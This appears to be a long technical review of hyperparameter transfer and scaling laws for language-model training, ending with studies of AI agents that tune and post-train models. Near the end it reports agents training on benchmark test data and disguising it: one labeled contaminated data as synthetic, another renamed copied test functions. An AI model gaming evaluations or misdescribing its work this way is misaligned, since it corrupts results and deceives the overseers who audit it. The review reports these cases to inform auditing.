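The robustness exponent is κ = α − 2β + γ. At width n, the remaining drift in the best learning rate adds a loss proportional to n^(γ−2β), while the loss that extra width could still remove is proportional to n^(−α). The ratio of the two is proportional to n^κ, so a negative κ means that errors in the transferred rate matter less in wider models. muP had a κ of −2.64, so doubling the width cuts the ratio to about a sixth. This estimate is less precise than it looks, because the data cannot determine β if the best rate hardly moves with width, and the fitting procedure then assumes fast convergence.

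The third measure is the asymptotic loss gap, which is how much higher a parametrization's lowest loss is than that of the best parametrization tested, at infinite width. It penalizes parametrizations that make the learning rate easy to transfer but produce a worse model.

Standard parametrization had a negative κ and a loss gap only slightly worse than muP's. It was less predictable, with an error about three times muP's 0.0034, because training was often unstable near the best learning rate. Keeping the embedding learning rate constant, with no other change, made it match muP on all three measures. Lowering the embedding learning rate in muP as 1/n made training unstable again.

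Kalra and Barkeshli found that cutting the embedding learning rate partway through a muP run raised the final loss by 0.1 to 0.2, and that earlier cuts did more damage. Raising the rate early in a standard run removed the instabilities. Kalra and Barkeshli do not explain why a layer that learns too slowly should make training unstable.

The other three changes mattered less or had mixed effects. The initial variance of the output weights made almost no difference, which agrees with Lingle's sweeps. Training the normalization layers faster made standard parametrization less stable, and training them more slowly in muP did no harm. Changing the attention scaling alone, in either direction, made κ strongly positive, even though the head size was fixed at 64, so the change was again only a constant factor.

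### Do the two explanations conflict?

The two studies mostly concern different settings. Kosson and colleagues varied the learning rate and weight decay of the hidden layers and never scaled the embedding learning rate with width. Kalra and Barkeshli varied the embedding learning rate but always lowered the hidden-layer rate as 1/n and kept ηλ constant, which is the independent weight decay that Kosson and colleagues recommend. A wide model may well need both a high embedding learning rate throughout training and relative updates in its hidden layers that start small and later match those of a narrow model.

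Studies disagree about how much weight decay contributes to transfer. Kalra and Barkeshli got reliable transfer without decay by using a standard parametrization with muP's embedding learning rate and attention scaling, and decay alone could not fix unstable parametrizations. Moderate decay made the losses more predictable, but in runs of fixed length, decay widened the asymptotic loss gap from about 0.01 to about 1 at the strongest settings. When they gave larger models proportionally more data, the loss gap nearly vanished, but κ rose toward zero as decay increased.

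Kosson and colleagues also saw partial transfer without weight decay, better than with standard decay but worse than with independent decay. They attribute this to weights without decay continuing to grow in proportion to the learning rate, which makes relative changes end up similar across widths. Their runs were twice as long as the fixed-length runs of Kalra and Barkeshli, so decay had more time to have an effect. Neither experiment varied the hidden-layer learning rate, the embedding learning rate and the scaling of weight decay together, so their relative importance is still unsettled.

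### What has been proved

*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) contains the first proof of learning rate transfer. It concerns a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by one matrix after another with no activation functions in between. Plain gradient descent trains the L hidden matrices on squared error, while the input and output weights stay at their initial values.

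The simplest case is a single training example with input x and target y. Let k be the average squared entry of x. Under muP the initial output weights are so small that the network's output starts near zero. After one step, the output of a very wide network is about η·L·k·y, because terms with higher powers of η vanish as the width grows. The output equals the target when

η = 1/(L·k)

With k = 1 and three hidden layers, the best learning rate is 1/3 at any large width. For m examples, the limit is (m/L) · yᵀKy/‖Ky‖², where y now holds all the targets and K holds the similarities between inputs. The best rate at width n differs from this limit by on the order of 1/√n, so a network four times as wide is about twice as close. Under standard parametrization, the best rate after one step shrinks to zero as width grows.

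After more steps, the output is a more complicated polynomial in η, but its coefficients still converge as the network widens. Hayou shows that, for any fixed number of steps, the best learning rate converges to a positive constant as width grows, provided the limiting loss has a single lowest point. In experiments, transfer also held for networks with activation functions and the Adam optimizer, which the proof does not cover.

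The theorem cannot settle the dispute over weight decay and embeddings. It covers plain gradient descent, for which muP does not lower the hidden learning rate as width grows, so the proof never uses the 1/n rule that Kosson and colleagues question. The theorem's setup also has no weight decay, and the input layer, which corresponds to the embedding layer, is not trained.

It is still unclear why the best learning rate settles at a much smaller width than the loss does, a puzzle Yang and colleagues raised in 2022. Tuning on a proxy model depends on this gap, because the proxy must be wide enough for the best rate to have settled, yet narrow enough that a wider model is still much better. In Lingle's largest series, the best base rate moved by only a factor of two between 2 million and 10 billion parameters, while the loss fell from 3.77 to 2.16. Hayou's proof does not explain the gap, since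 it shows how fast the best rate converges only for the first training step.

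## Fitted laws and transfer across depth, batch size and training length

Maximal update parametrization changes the model so that the best learning rate hardly moves with width. The alternative is to keep the standard model, let the best rate move and predict where it will go from a formula fitted to small runs. Such a fitted hyperparameter law is usually a power law in the model size N and the number of training tokens D, here for the learning rate η:

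η = c · N^a · D^b

Taking logarithms of the power law η = c·N^a·D^b gives log η = log c + a·log N + b·log D, which is linear in log N and log D and so easy to fit.

### Two laws and an extrapolation

The Chinese company DeepSeek published an early law of this kind with its DeepSeek LLM models in 2024. The law uses only the compute budget C, which is roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, and B is the batch size in tokens:

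η ≈ 0.3 · C^(−0.125)

B ≈ 0.29 · C^0.327

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, separate model size from data. Their formulas, known as Step Law, are:

η = 1.79 · N^(−0.713) · D^0.307

B = 0.58 · D^0.571

The fit used results from 3,700 models, which took nearly a million GPU-hours to train. The models had between 60 million and 1 billion parameters and were trained on 2 to 100 billion tokens. For each model size and amount of data, the loss formed a bowl with a flat bottom, so a formula that predicts settings close to the best ones raises the loss only slightly.

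For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, Step Law gives a learning rate of 0.0016 and a batch size of 1.1 million tokens, while DeepSeek's law gives about 0.0008 and 1.8 million. Li and colleagues trained 120 models at this size to find the true optimum. Step Law's settings came within 0.09% of the lowest loss, and DeepSeek's within 0.93%.

Part of that gap may come from the schedule. Li and colleagues always lower the learning rate to 0.00001 by the end of training, while many teams stop at a tenth of the peak. When the final rate is a tenth of the peak, a high peak leaves a high final rate, which hurts the loss, so sweeps favor lower peaks. A law therefore suits the schedule it was fitted with.

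Now increase both numbers a hundredfold, to 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. Step Law gives:

η = 0.0016 × 100^(−0.713) × 100^0.307 ≈ 0.00025

B = 1.1 million × 100^0.571 ≈ 15 million tokens

DeepSeek's law gives almost the same learning rate but a batch of 37 million tokens.

If the true exponent for N is −0.663 instead of −0.713, the best learning rate is 100^0.05 = 1.26 times the predicted one, or about 0.00032. An error of 0.1 in the exponent would put the prediction off by a factor of 1.58. Such errors can easily go unnoticed in the small runs, because between 60 million and 1 billion parameters an error of 0.05 moves the best rate by only 15%, while neighboring learning rates in the sweep were 41% apart.

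Fitted laws can also predict settings outside the range tested. In *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training*, Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2026) fitted laws for models that resume pretraining on new data. They convert a model's starting loss on the new data into the compute needed to reach that loss from scratch, add the planned compute, and enter the total into the law. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the law predicted a learning rate of 0.00005, half the lowest rate in the small sweeps, and a batch size three times the largest. These settings worked well, with an average benchmark score of 51.3. A rate of 0.0005 scored 47.6, but 0.00003 scored 51.0, which was too close to 51.3 for the test to locate the optimum precisely.

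### Where the straight line bends

In *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the relation is straight on log axes. They trained GPT-2-style models with 22 to 707 million parameters on 5 to 100 billion tokens, with a fixed batch size. The best learning rate fell along a nearly straight line at first, then more slowly. A line fitted to the small runs therefore predicts too low a rate for the large ones.

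To measure the damage, they predicted the best rate for the largest model at 100 billion tokens from shorter runs of the same model. The budget below is the share of compute that a sweep at full length would have needed. The other columns give the extra training compute needed to match the loss at the best rate:

| Budget for the short runs | Line fitted to the learning rate | Line fitted to the effective learning rate |
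|---|---|---|
| 13% | 17.0% | 1.2% |
| 21% | 8.7% | 1.3% |
| 38% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The effective learning rate is the distance one step moves a weight matrix after the matrix is rescaled to length 1. Normalization layers cancel the size of most weight matrices, so only changes in their direction affect the output. The best effective rate stayed close to a straight line.

The bend comes from weight decay. Under AdamW, the size of the weights settles only after roughly 1/(2ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. Before then, the effective rate is proportional to η. Afterwards, it is proportional to √η, as in the analysis by Kosson and colleagues. Suppose a longer run needs half the effective rate. If the weights settle early, η must fall to a quarter, but if they stay unsettled for most of the run, halving η is enough. The curve flattens because longer runs need lower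 learning rates, and the weights take longer to settle at lower learning rates. At a learning rate of 0.000015 and a weight decay of 0.1, settling takes about 330,000 steps, which is longer than many complete runs.

Yang and colleagues also tried AdamH, an optimizer that holds the size of the weights and of each update fixed, which lets people set the effective rate directly. With AdamH, the best rate for a 64-million-parameter model followed an almost perfectly straight line as the data grew. Their largest model is small, so the bend could look different at the sizes where teams most need to extrapolate.

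### Transfer rules beyond width

Researchers have extended the rules of maximal update parametrization to depth, batch size and training length. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues, 2025) combines these rules into one set.

Each part of a transformer layer adds its output F(h) to a running representation h, so more layers add more in total. To compensate, a model with m times as many layers as the proxy computes

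h + m^(−α) · F(h)

with α between 1/2 and 1, and multiplies the learning rate of its hidden layers by m^(α−1). With four times as many layers, α = 1 quarters each contribution and leaves the learning rate alone, while α = 1/2 halves both. Earlier work had found that transfer got worse at α = 1/2. In the tests of Mlodozeniec and colleagues, the learning rate transferred at both values.

Batch size and training length matter through the number of steps. Over k steps at learning rate η and weight decay λ, random gradient noise moves the weights a distance of about η√k, and weight decay shrinks the old weights by an amount that depends on ηλk. If a run has s times as many steps, dividing both η and λ by √s keeps both quantities constant. For example, training on 16 times the data with a batch four times as large takes four times as many steps, so this rule halves η and λ. The settling time 1/(2ηλ)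 then grows fourfold and stays the same share of the run.

These are the multipliers for the hidden layers:

| Setting | Width × m | Depth × m | Steps × s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 1/m | m^(α−1) | 1/√s |
| Weight decay | m | 1 | 1/√s |
| Initial variance | 1/m | 1 | 1 |
| Adam's 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂ | 1 | 1 | 1/s |

The rule in the last row lengthens Adam's running averages so that they cover the same share of a longer run. A model four times as wide that trains for four times as many steps needs twice the proxy's weight decay, because the extra width quadruples it and the extra steps halve it. Without the adjustments, the best learning rate shifted with both batch size and training length.

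The rules also let people tune each part of the model separately. Mlodozeniec and colleagues divided a 50-million-parameter model into 13 types of module and gave each its own learning rate, weight decay, initialization scale and Adam constants. This makes dozens of settings, too many to reasonably choose by hand, so the tuning has to be automated. Random search did badly because training diverged abruptly in many regions of the search space, so they used an evolutionary search that starts from good settings and changes them gradually. The small model needed 2.3 times as much training to reach the same loss with the best shared settings as with separate ones. After transfer to a much larger run, the separate settings still sped up training by a factor of 1.32.

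These rules adjust the other settings to a new batch size but do not determine which batch size is best. In *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the best batch size changes during a run with a constant learning rate. Small batches needed less data than large ones to reach a moderate loss, but more to reach a low loss. A batch size chosen from a short proxy run can therefore be too small for the full run. In one test, raising the batch size in stages from 2 to 6 million tokens gave a lower loss than keeping it at 4 million.

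### Fitting against transfer

Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, compared the two approaches on mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts. Each token passes through only a few of them, so the model can have far more parameters than it uses for any one token.

The fitted law comes from four models with 550 million to 3 billion total parameters, each trained at six or seven learning rates. The runs lasted about 120 billion tokens, and fitted loss curves were used to extrapolate to longer runs. The resulting best learning rate is proportional to N^(−0.22) · D^(−0.35). For transfer, the learning rate and initialization scale were tuned on proxy models with 2 billion parameters, and then the rules for width, depth, weight decay and training length were applied.

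They then trained models with 4 and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, using the fitted learning rate and the transferred one in separate runs. At both sizes, the models with the fitted rate did better on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, and on its Chinese counterpart, CMMLU. After another 100 billion tokens with a falling learning rate, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.5% on MMLU with the fitted rate and 42.2% with transfer. On CMMLU, it scored 42.8% with the fitted rate and 40.6% with transfer.

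Zhou and colleagues argue that modern models no longer need a separate learning rate for each kind of layer. They tuned the learning rates of the embeddings, output layer, hidden layers and expert router one at a time. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the best embedding rate was about twice the shared rate and the best output rate about half, but using these values changed the loss by no more than 0.01 later in training. AdamW's updates were also about the same size in every layer.

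The researchers credit much of this stability to query-key normalization, which keeps the query and key vectors at a fixed scale. Under standard parametrization, attention scores did not grow with width, but when the researchers left the normalization out of the calculation, the scores grew as muP's theory predicts.

The comparison is weaker evidence about the width rule than it seems, because the 4-billion-parameter model had a width of 768 and its proxy a width of 512, so the rule was tested over only a 1.5-fold change in width. The gap could just as well come from the initialization or the rule for training length. The narrow range may also explain why separate embedding learning rates mattered so little here, while Kalra and Barkeshli found the embedding learning rate decisive at widths up to 2,048. Mlodozeniec and colleagues got their speedup by tuning many other settings in addition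 to the learning rate.

The two fitted laws also differ on how the best learning rate changes with the number of training tokens, D. It rises as D^0.307 under Step Law and falls as D^(−0.35) in the fit by Zhou and colleagues. Step Law lets the batch grow with D, and larger batches need higher rates, while Zhou and colleagues kept the batch at 4 million tokens. Dividing Step Law's rate by the square root of its batch size leaves D^0.02, which is almost flat. Batch size therefore explains why the rate rises under Step Law, but not why it falls in the other fit. Some of the remaining difference may come from the constant learning rate that Zhou and colleagues used, because their runs had no final decay to reduce the noise from a high rate.

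### The two-step method for a 155-billion-parameter model

*Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) describes muP and Step Law as complementary, since muP handles width at a fixed amount of data and Step Law adds the effect of data. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Scale Step by Step*, combined the two to train a mixture-of-experts model at the Korean company Kakao. The model has 155 billion parameters, with 17 billion active for each token, and was trained on 10 trillion tokens.

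The first step uses muP for width. As the model gets wider, the number of experts grows in proportion, but the number of experts used per token and the hidden width of each expert stay fixed. The second matrix in an expert therefore keeps the same number of inputs, so its learning rate stays constant while those of most other hidden matrices fall. In short tests, the same base learning rate was best from 0.6 to 30.7 billion total parameters.

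The second step fits a line relating the best learning rate to training length. The researchers trained a 10.8-billion-parameter proxy, a quarter as wide as the target, on about 500 billion tokens at each of five learning rates. Every 10 billion tokens, they averaged recent checkpoints to imitate the effect of a final decay and estimated the best learning rate for that training length. A line through the estimates from 255 to 502 billion tokens gave a learning rate of 0.000385 at 10 trillion tokens. The full run took 98 times as much compute as the five proxy runs together.

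To check the method, Kim and colleagues fitted a line only to the estimates up to about 350 billion tokens and used it to predict the best rates near 500 billion. The predictions were only 3% to 6% too high, but the check extends the line by less than a factor of 1.5, while the real prediction extends it by a factor of 20. Extending the test line to 10 trillion tokens gives a rate of about 0.0005, about 30% higher than the one Kakao used.

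The bend that Yang and colleagues describe should matter less here. With a weight decay of 0.1 and muP's reduction for width, the hidden weights would settle after about 50,000 of more than 300,000 steps, if Kakao's optimizer, Muon, behaves like AdamW in this respect. The full run had no loss spikes and produced a competitive model, so the learning rate was usable. It is unknown whether it was the best one, because even a sweep on a model a tenth of the size would have taken about half the compute of the full run.

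### A loss spike that the small models did not show

A fitted law describes the best settings among runs that trained normally, so it cannot predict an instability that appears only in larger models. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports such a case. The model has 80 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, and trained on 17.5 trillion tokens in its main stage. The team fitted laws to models with about 5 and 10 billion parameters, trained on at most 600 billion tokens. These laws predicted a learning rate of 0.00082, with a standard deviation of 0.00021 between fits to different validation texts.

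In a preliminary run at the predicted rate, the outputs of the expert layers grew rapidly and the loss spiked, which had not happened in the smaller models. The team then built a model with fewer layers but the same width and the same number of experts per token, and it failed in the same way. This suggests that the problem depends more on width than on depth, and it let the team test remedies with much less compute.

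Changing how the model assigns tokens to experts did not remove the instability. Clipping large values inside the experts made benchmark scores worse. An extra normalization step, combined with another change to the architecture, worked but slowed training by about 5%. The team finally added a penalty on the expert outputs x₁, …, x_n for each token:

penalty = (log Σ exp(xⱼ))²

The logarithm of the sum is close to the largest output when one output dominates. With 2,048 outputs near zero, the logarithm is about 7.6 and the penalty is 58. If one output rises to 30, the penalty rises to about 900, and almost all of the gradient acts on that output, pushing it down. If one output fell to −30 instead, the penalty would hardly change.

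Yandex first suspected that the learning rate was too high. Instead of lowering it, the usual response, the team kept the value from the formula and added a small multiple of this penalty to the loss. Training then stayed stable, and benchmark scores did not drop. The formula may not have caused the spike, since the baseline run had already shown the same growth and spike, and the report gives no comparison at a lower rate.

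In separate runs of 2 trillion tokens, switching to the new hyperparameters raised the average benchmark score from 68.6% to 69.1%, while an earlier change of training data had raised it from 63.0% to 67.0%. Mathematics scores rose by 3.3 points, but scores on programming and a set of harder exam questions each fell by about one point.

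## Language-model agents as hyperparameter tuners

Yandex's engineers ended their loss spike by adding a penalty to the training code, which a sweep over the existing settings could not have found. A language-model agent, a language model that runs commands and edits files in a loop, can change the code itself. Its search space includes every edit that leaves a working program, such as a new layer type or a different optimizer. An agent can also give a reason for each proposal in plain language, while CMA-ES or a Gaussian process outputs only numbers.

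### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released a small system of this kind called autoresearch. The agent tunes a small language model on a single GPU. As *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* describes it, one file holds the data pipeline and the evaluation, and the agent may not change it. A second file, train.py, holds the model, the optimizer and all their settings, and the agent may change anything in it. A third gives the agent its instructions in plain English. The procedure is:

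1. Run the original code to get a baseline score.
2. Edit train.py and save the new version.
3. Train the model for exactly 300 seconds.
4. Measure bits per byte on about 21 million tokens of validation text.
5. Keep the edit if the score improved, otherwise restore the previous version. Return to step 2.

If h is the current file, h′ the edited one and F the validation score, the rule in step 5 is

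h ← h′ if F(h′) < F(h), otherwise h stays as it is

People chose the metric, the evaluation text and the five-minute time limit, but they delegated the choice of edits to the agent. An edit that makes each training step 10% slower leaves time for about 9% fewer steps, so it is kept only if the model learns enough more per step to compensate. The best settings therefore depend on the GPU, and the short runs favor changes that help early in training.

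Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger but still fairly small model and cut its training time by 11%. So together the changes also helped a model other than the one on which the agent found them, although some of the 20 may have contributed nothing.

The keep-or-revert rule is greedy and could in principle get stuck. *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (Yitao Li, 2026) compared it with simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck. When a language model proposed the candidates, the greedy rule did as well or better and needed two to three times fewer evaluations.

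According to Kahn, some critics said Karpathy had mostly rediscovered AutoML, the field that automates the design and tuning of models. Karpathy replied that his agent is far more powerful than older architecture-search methods because it writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can use the internet.

### Agents against classical tuners

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) tested this on autoresearch itself. A script extracted 14 hyperparameters from the training file, including depth, batch size and four learning rates, and the researchers set a range for each. They compared nine tuners. Four were classical: random search, TPE, CMA-ES and SMAC, a form of Bayesian optimization with decision trees as its surrogate. Four relied on a language model: two versions of LLAMBO, which replaces the surrogate with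 a language model, and two agents, one limited to the 14 settings and one allowed to edit the code. The ninth was a hybrid called Centaur.

Each tuner had 24 hours of training time on one GPU, in five-minute trials, and the researchers repeated each search with three random seeds. The budget didn't count the time the language models took to produce proposals. The main experiments used Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, and further runs used Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. All searches started from a score of about 0.991, and lower is better:

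| Tuner | Best bits per byte | Standard deviation | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur, Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur, Qwen 27B | 0.9763 | 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% |
| Code-editing agent, Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 | 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16% |
| Code-editing agent, Qwen 27B | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12% |
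| Code-editing agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9826 | 0.0004 | 3% |
| LLAMBO, original version | 0.9862 | 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, Optuna version | 0.9882 | 0.0012 | 61% |
| Agent limited to 14 settings, Qwen 27B | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1% |

Within the fixed search space, TPE and CMA-ES clearly beat the methods that relied on a language model alone. The agent limited to 14 settings hardly improved on the starting point because it changed the settings very little between trials. The original version of LLAMBO varied the settings widely and ran out of memory in nearly half its trials, even though it had information on which earlier trials had failed.

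Letting the Qwen agent edit code closed about two-thirds of its gap to TPE, though the classical methods reached a similar score about four times faster. With Opus 4.6, the gap shrank to 0.0002. Ferreira and colleagues still say this falls short of TPE, but the result is a tie, since they ran three seeds and the standard deviations are about ten times the gap. Among small models, a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters made no progress by editing code, and the code written by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite failed in 87% to 94% of trials.

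Centaur combines the two approaches. CMA-ES proposes settings for every trial. On 30% of trials, the language model receives that proposal, the mean, step size and covariance that CMA-ES has learned, and the best and most recent results. It can then replace the proposed settings with its own, and nearly always does. CMA-ES learns from the outcome either way. In one trial, CMA-ES proposed a batch of 133,143 tokens and long-range attention in every layer. The language model changed the batch to 131,072, a power of two that suits GPU hardware, and switched to short-range attention, which needs less memory. This trial gave the best result so far in that search.

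With Opus 4.6, Centaur's lead over TPE is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real. With the Qwen models, the lead is 0.0005 or less and could easily be due to chance. The language model also has to make only a minority of the proposals. When the 27-billion-parameter model made 80% of them, the score worsened to 0.9902.

The study covers one task, and its language models could not look up papers or documentation. Stronger models have appeared since, including Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

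### Newer comparisons

Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026) used Opus 4.8 in *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*. Their agent, Sara, operates a Bayesian optimization program and can request proposals, inspect the surrogate's uncertainty, narrow the search ranges and overrule the program's suggestion. On mathematical test functions with all identifying details hidden, Sara did about as well as Ax, a standard Bayesian optimization package, while LLAMBO and Centaur sometimes did worse than random sampling. On neural-network tuning tasks that came with a description of the training setup, Sara and LLAMBO started strongly, but both ended at about the same level as Ax. A stronger model's knowledge apparently helped early in the search without much improving the final result.

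Two more comparisons suggest that language models are weak at plain numerical search. In *STaSBO*'s tests (2026), a language model that proposed settings directly had an average rank of 11.8, behind random search at 11.2. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 agents on 30 machine-learning tasks. The agents improved their models but had trouble refining settings over many rounds and diagnosing problems from complex logs.

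Agents have a clearer advantage when they can change more than the existing settings. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) compared Opus 4.6 with full freedom to Opus 4.6 limited to random search and TPE over those settings, using the same computing budget. Tuning alone achieved about half of the full-freedom gain on two tasks and only a small fraction of it on the others. On Mars-Bench, where the unrestricted agent replaced the pretrained network, its gain was more than ten times the gain from tuning alone.

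In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, Xiaoyi Li (2026) analyzed 10,469 experiments that two agents ran on detecting collisions in dashcam video. Architecture explained 94% of the variation in performance, and the hyperparameters within an architecture explained 6%. These shares depend on the options in the search space, since including a few very bad architectures would raise the share explained by architecture. Still, agents seem most useful for decisions that earlier tuners left to people.

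### Rewriting the optimizer during a run

Bai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Optimizers*, let an agent change the training procedure while a model trains. Their system, OPAL, uses Claude Opus 5.5 to write two programs, one that updates the weights at every step and one that takes measurements the agent chooses, such as the size of the gradients in each part of the network. The agent reads the measurements at intervals and can rewrite either program. Unlike population-based training, OPAL needs only one training run.

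The researchers mainly tested cases for which nobody had tuned a recipe. They trained a GPT model with 162 million parameters on Chinese, Thai and Kyrgyz text, and on English text with a quarter of the usual batch size. In each case OPAL matched or beat the best of five recipes taken from a public leaderboard. Other tests started from a published recipe. FID in the table measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, and lower is better in every row:

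| Task | Measure | Fixed recipe | OPAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic text, official recipe | Bits per sentence | 83.48 | 81.11 |
| Amharic text, best recipe from a sweep | Bits per sentence | 80.89 | 80.73 |
| Images, LightningDiT-XL/1 | FID with guidance | 2.18 | 1.83 |
| Images, RAEv2-B | FID | 3.39 | 3.19 |

On Amharic, an ordinary sweep over four learning rates did slightly better than OPAL starting from the official recipe, but it needed four full training runs. Starting OPAL from the sweep's best learning rate gained another 0.16, too small a difference to conclude much from when most of the experiments ran only once. On LightningDiT, the agent moved most of the large weight matrices from AdamW to Muon after 800 steps. The comparison includes no fixed run with Muon, so some of the improvement may come from choosing a better standard optimizer at the start rather than from adjusting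 during the run.

A test with corrupted data gives better evidence that the agent reacts to events during training. The researchers inserted four stretches of random images and labels into the training of an image classifier without telling the agent. The first two lowered OPAL's test accuracy by 50 and 66 percentage points, about as much as the fixed optimizers lost. The agent then wrote a filter that held back batches with unusually high loss. Accuracy fell by 12 points in the third stretch and did not fall in the fourth, while fixed optimizers with their own spike protection still lost 28 to 76 points each time.

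About 100 agent decisions on LightningDiT cost $6.42, compared with about $510 for the GPU time. Runs that paused for each decision took 1.3 to 4.4 times as long as a run without an agent, but letting training continue while the agent worked reduced this to between 1.01 and 1.14 times. OPAL does not yet properly support training that splits a model across many GPUs, which large-scale pretraining requires. Its gains were smaller on the leaderboard's original task, which is short and which many people had already tuned.

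### Running all of post-training

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a broader task. Each agent gets a base model, one benchmark on which to improve it, internet access and ten hours on one GPU, but no training data, starter code or hyperparameters. Pairing each of four base models with each of seven benchmarks makes 28 tasks.

The best agent in the March 2026 version, Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%. The untrained base models scored 7.5%, and the developers' own instruction-tuned versions scored 51.1%. Showing the base models a few worked examples in the prompt, with no training, gave 18.1%, so much of the early gain probably came from learning the answer format. *TrainExplorer* (2026) has since reported 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.0% for its own team of agents.

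Agents can already beat developers' official models on a narrow target. One agent trained Gemma 3 4B to 89% on a test of function calling, while Google's version scored 67%. But the agent only had to improve that one score, while Google was training a general assistant.

Nearly all the agents chose supervised fine-tuning and then spent their time on data and hyperparameters. Opus 4.6 typically wrote three to eight versions of its training script per task, sometimes more. In one run, Opus 4.5 tried to train a model on 203,178 programming examples, and the job timed out after almost six hours. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples and doubled the batch size, and the resulting model scored 28.7% on a coding test. A last run with 30,000 examples scored 37.3%. The time limit determined the dataset and batch sizes at least as much as the score did.

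### Do written reasons make choices easier to check?

An agent's written reason for a change helps when it refers to something a person can verify. In one of the OPAL runs, the agent halved one module's learning rate because the cosine between that module's consecutive gradients was about −0.22, which suggests that successive steps were partly undoing each other. Anyone with the logs can recompute the cosine. In another run, the agent alternated between two learning rates for a few hundred steps each and kept the one that lowered the loss faster.

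The same agent had earlier raised a learning rate, partly reversed the change, and then written that its previous explanation was wrong. A reviewer who approved the decision because of that explanation would have approved a mistake.

An agent's reasons are also weak evidence when one experiment changes several things. *TrainExplorer* describes an agent that added examples with worked reasoning and, in the same run, started packing several short examples into each training sequence. No explanation can establish which change affected the score, so *TrainExplorer* allows only one change per experiment. This rule also helped the search, raising the average from 34.2% to 37.8% with the smallest base model.

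Rank and colleagues found some misleading descriptions. Kimi K2.5 labeled training data that contained test problems as synthetic examples, and Opus 4.6 renamed functions copied from the test, apparently to disguise them. Other scripts had comments that openly described the violations. One script was described as containing the exact text of two test questions with their answers, and another as repeating the data to overfit the benchmark. Reading only the comments would have missed some violations, so a reviewer also has to check the code and the data.

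Sara's instructions require the agent to state what it believes and what it hopes to learn before each trial, partly so that people can audit its decisions later. Brunzema and colleagues set out to measure how well Sara searches, so their work leaves open whether these statements help anyone find errors. Keep-or-revert leaves less to review. After Karpathy's 700 experiments, a reviewer would need to examine only the 20 edits that were kept.

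### Repeated selection on one validation set

If 700 candidates are equally good and their scores have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, the best score will be about 3.1σ too favorable on average. Some of this error comes from the random seed, and retraining with a new seed exposes it. The rest comes from the particular validation text and shows up only when the model is evaluated on fresh text.

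For autoresearch, the second part is probably small. Suppose the difference between two models' losses on the same token has a standard deviation of 0.3. Over 21 million independent tokens, the standard error of the average difference is 0.3/√21,000,000, or about 0.00007 per token. At four bytes per token, this is about 0.00002 bits per byte, and 3.1 times that is 0.00007. The searches of Ferreira and colleagues improved the score by up to 0.017. The true error is larger because neighboring tokens are not independent, but even an error ten times as large would account for only a small part of the gain.

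There is little direct evidence on whether the gains from agent tuning hold on new data. Ferreira and colleagues compare tuners by the same validation score that guided each search, usually over 300 or more trials, so their results do not measure how much of the gain would hold on new text. The 11% saving on Karpathy's larger model suggests that his agent's changes did not score well only by luck. In another OPAL experiment, the agent trained an image classifier on partly mislabeled data and used a validation set to choose the final weights, without access to the test set. The classifier reached 78.6% on the test set, compared with 77.5% for the best AdamW baseline, which also used the validation set for its final choice.

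The risk is greater when the evaluation is small and the agent can read the questions. The 37.3% in the coding example was measured on 150 problems, so its standard error is about 4 points. CMA-ES receives only one number from each trial, but an agent can look at individual failures. Opus 4.6 identified the function-calling questions its model had failed and generated training data aimed at them. Some agents in *PostTrainBench* broke the rules by training on the test data. An automated audit flagged 23 cases of contamination among the newly evaluated agents, 12 of them in Opus 4.6's 84 runs, though the auditing model can make mistakes.

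In *RSI-Opt* (2026), an agent also edits the optimizer during training, but the final evaluation metric is hidden from it. An outer program reads the metric only after the run ends, so the agent can't tune to it within a run. But if the outer program then uses the results to improve the agent's instructions for later runs, the metric becomes part of the selection too.

### Use inside companies

No frontier laboratory appears to have said publicly that agents now run its hyperparameter sweeps. Karpathy predicted that all of them will use agents this way, with groups of agents tuning small models and promoting the best ideas to larger ones. Kahn also reports that Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, tried autoresearch on internal data and announced a 19% performance gain after 37 overnight experiments.

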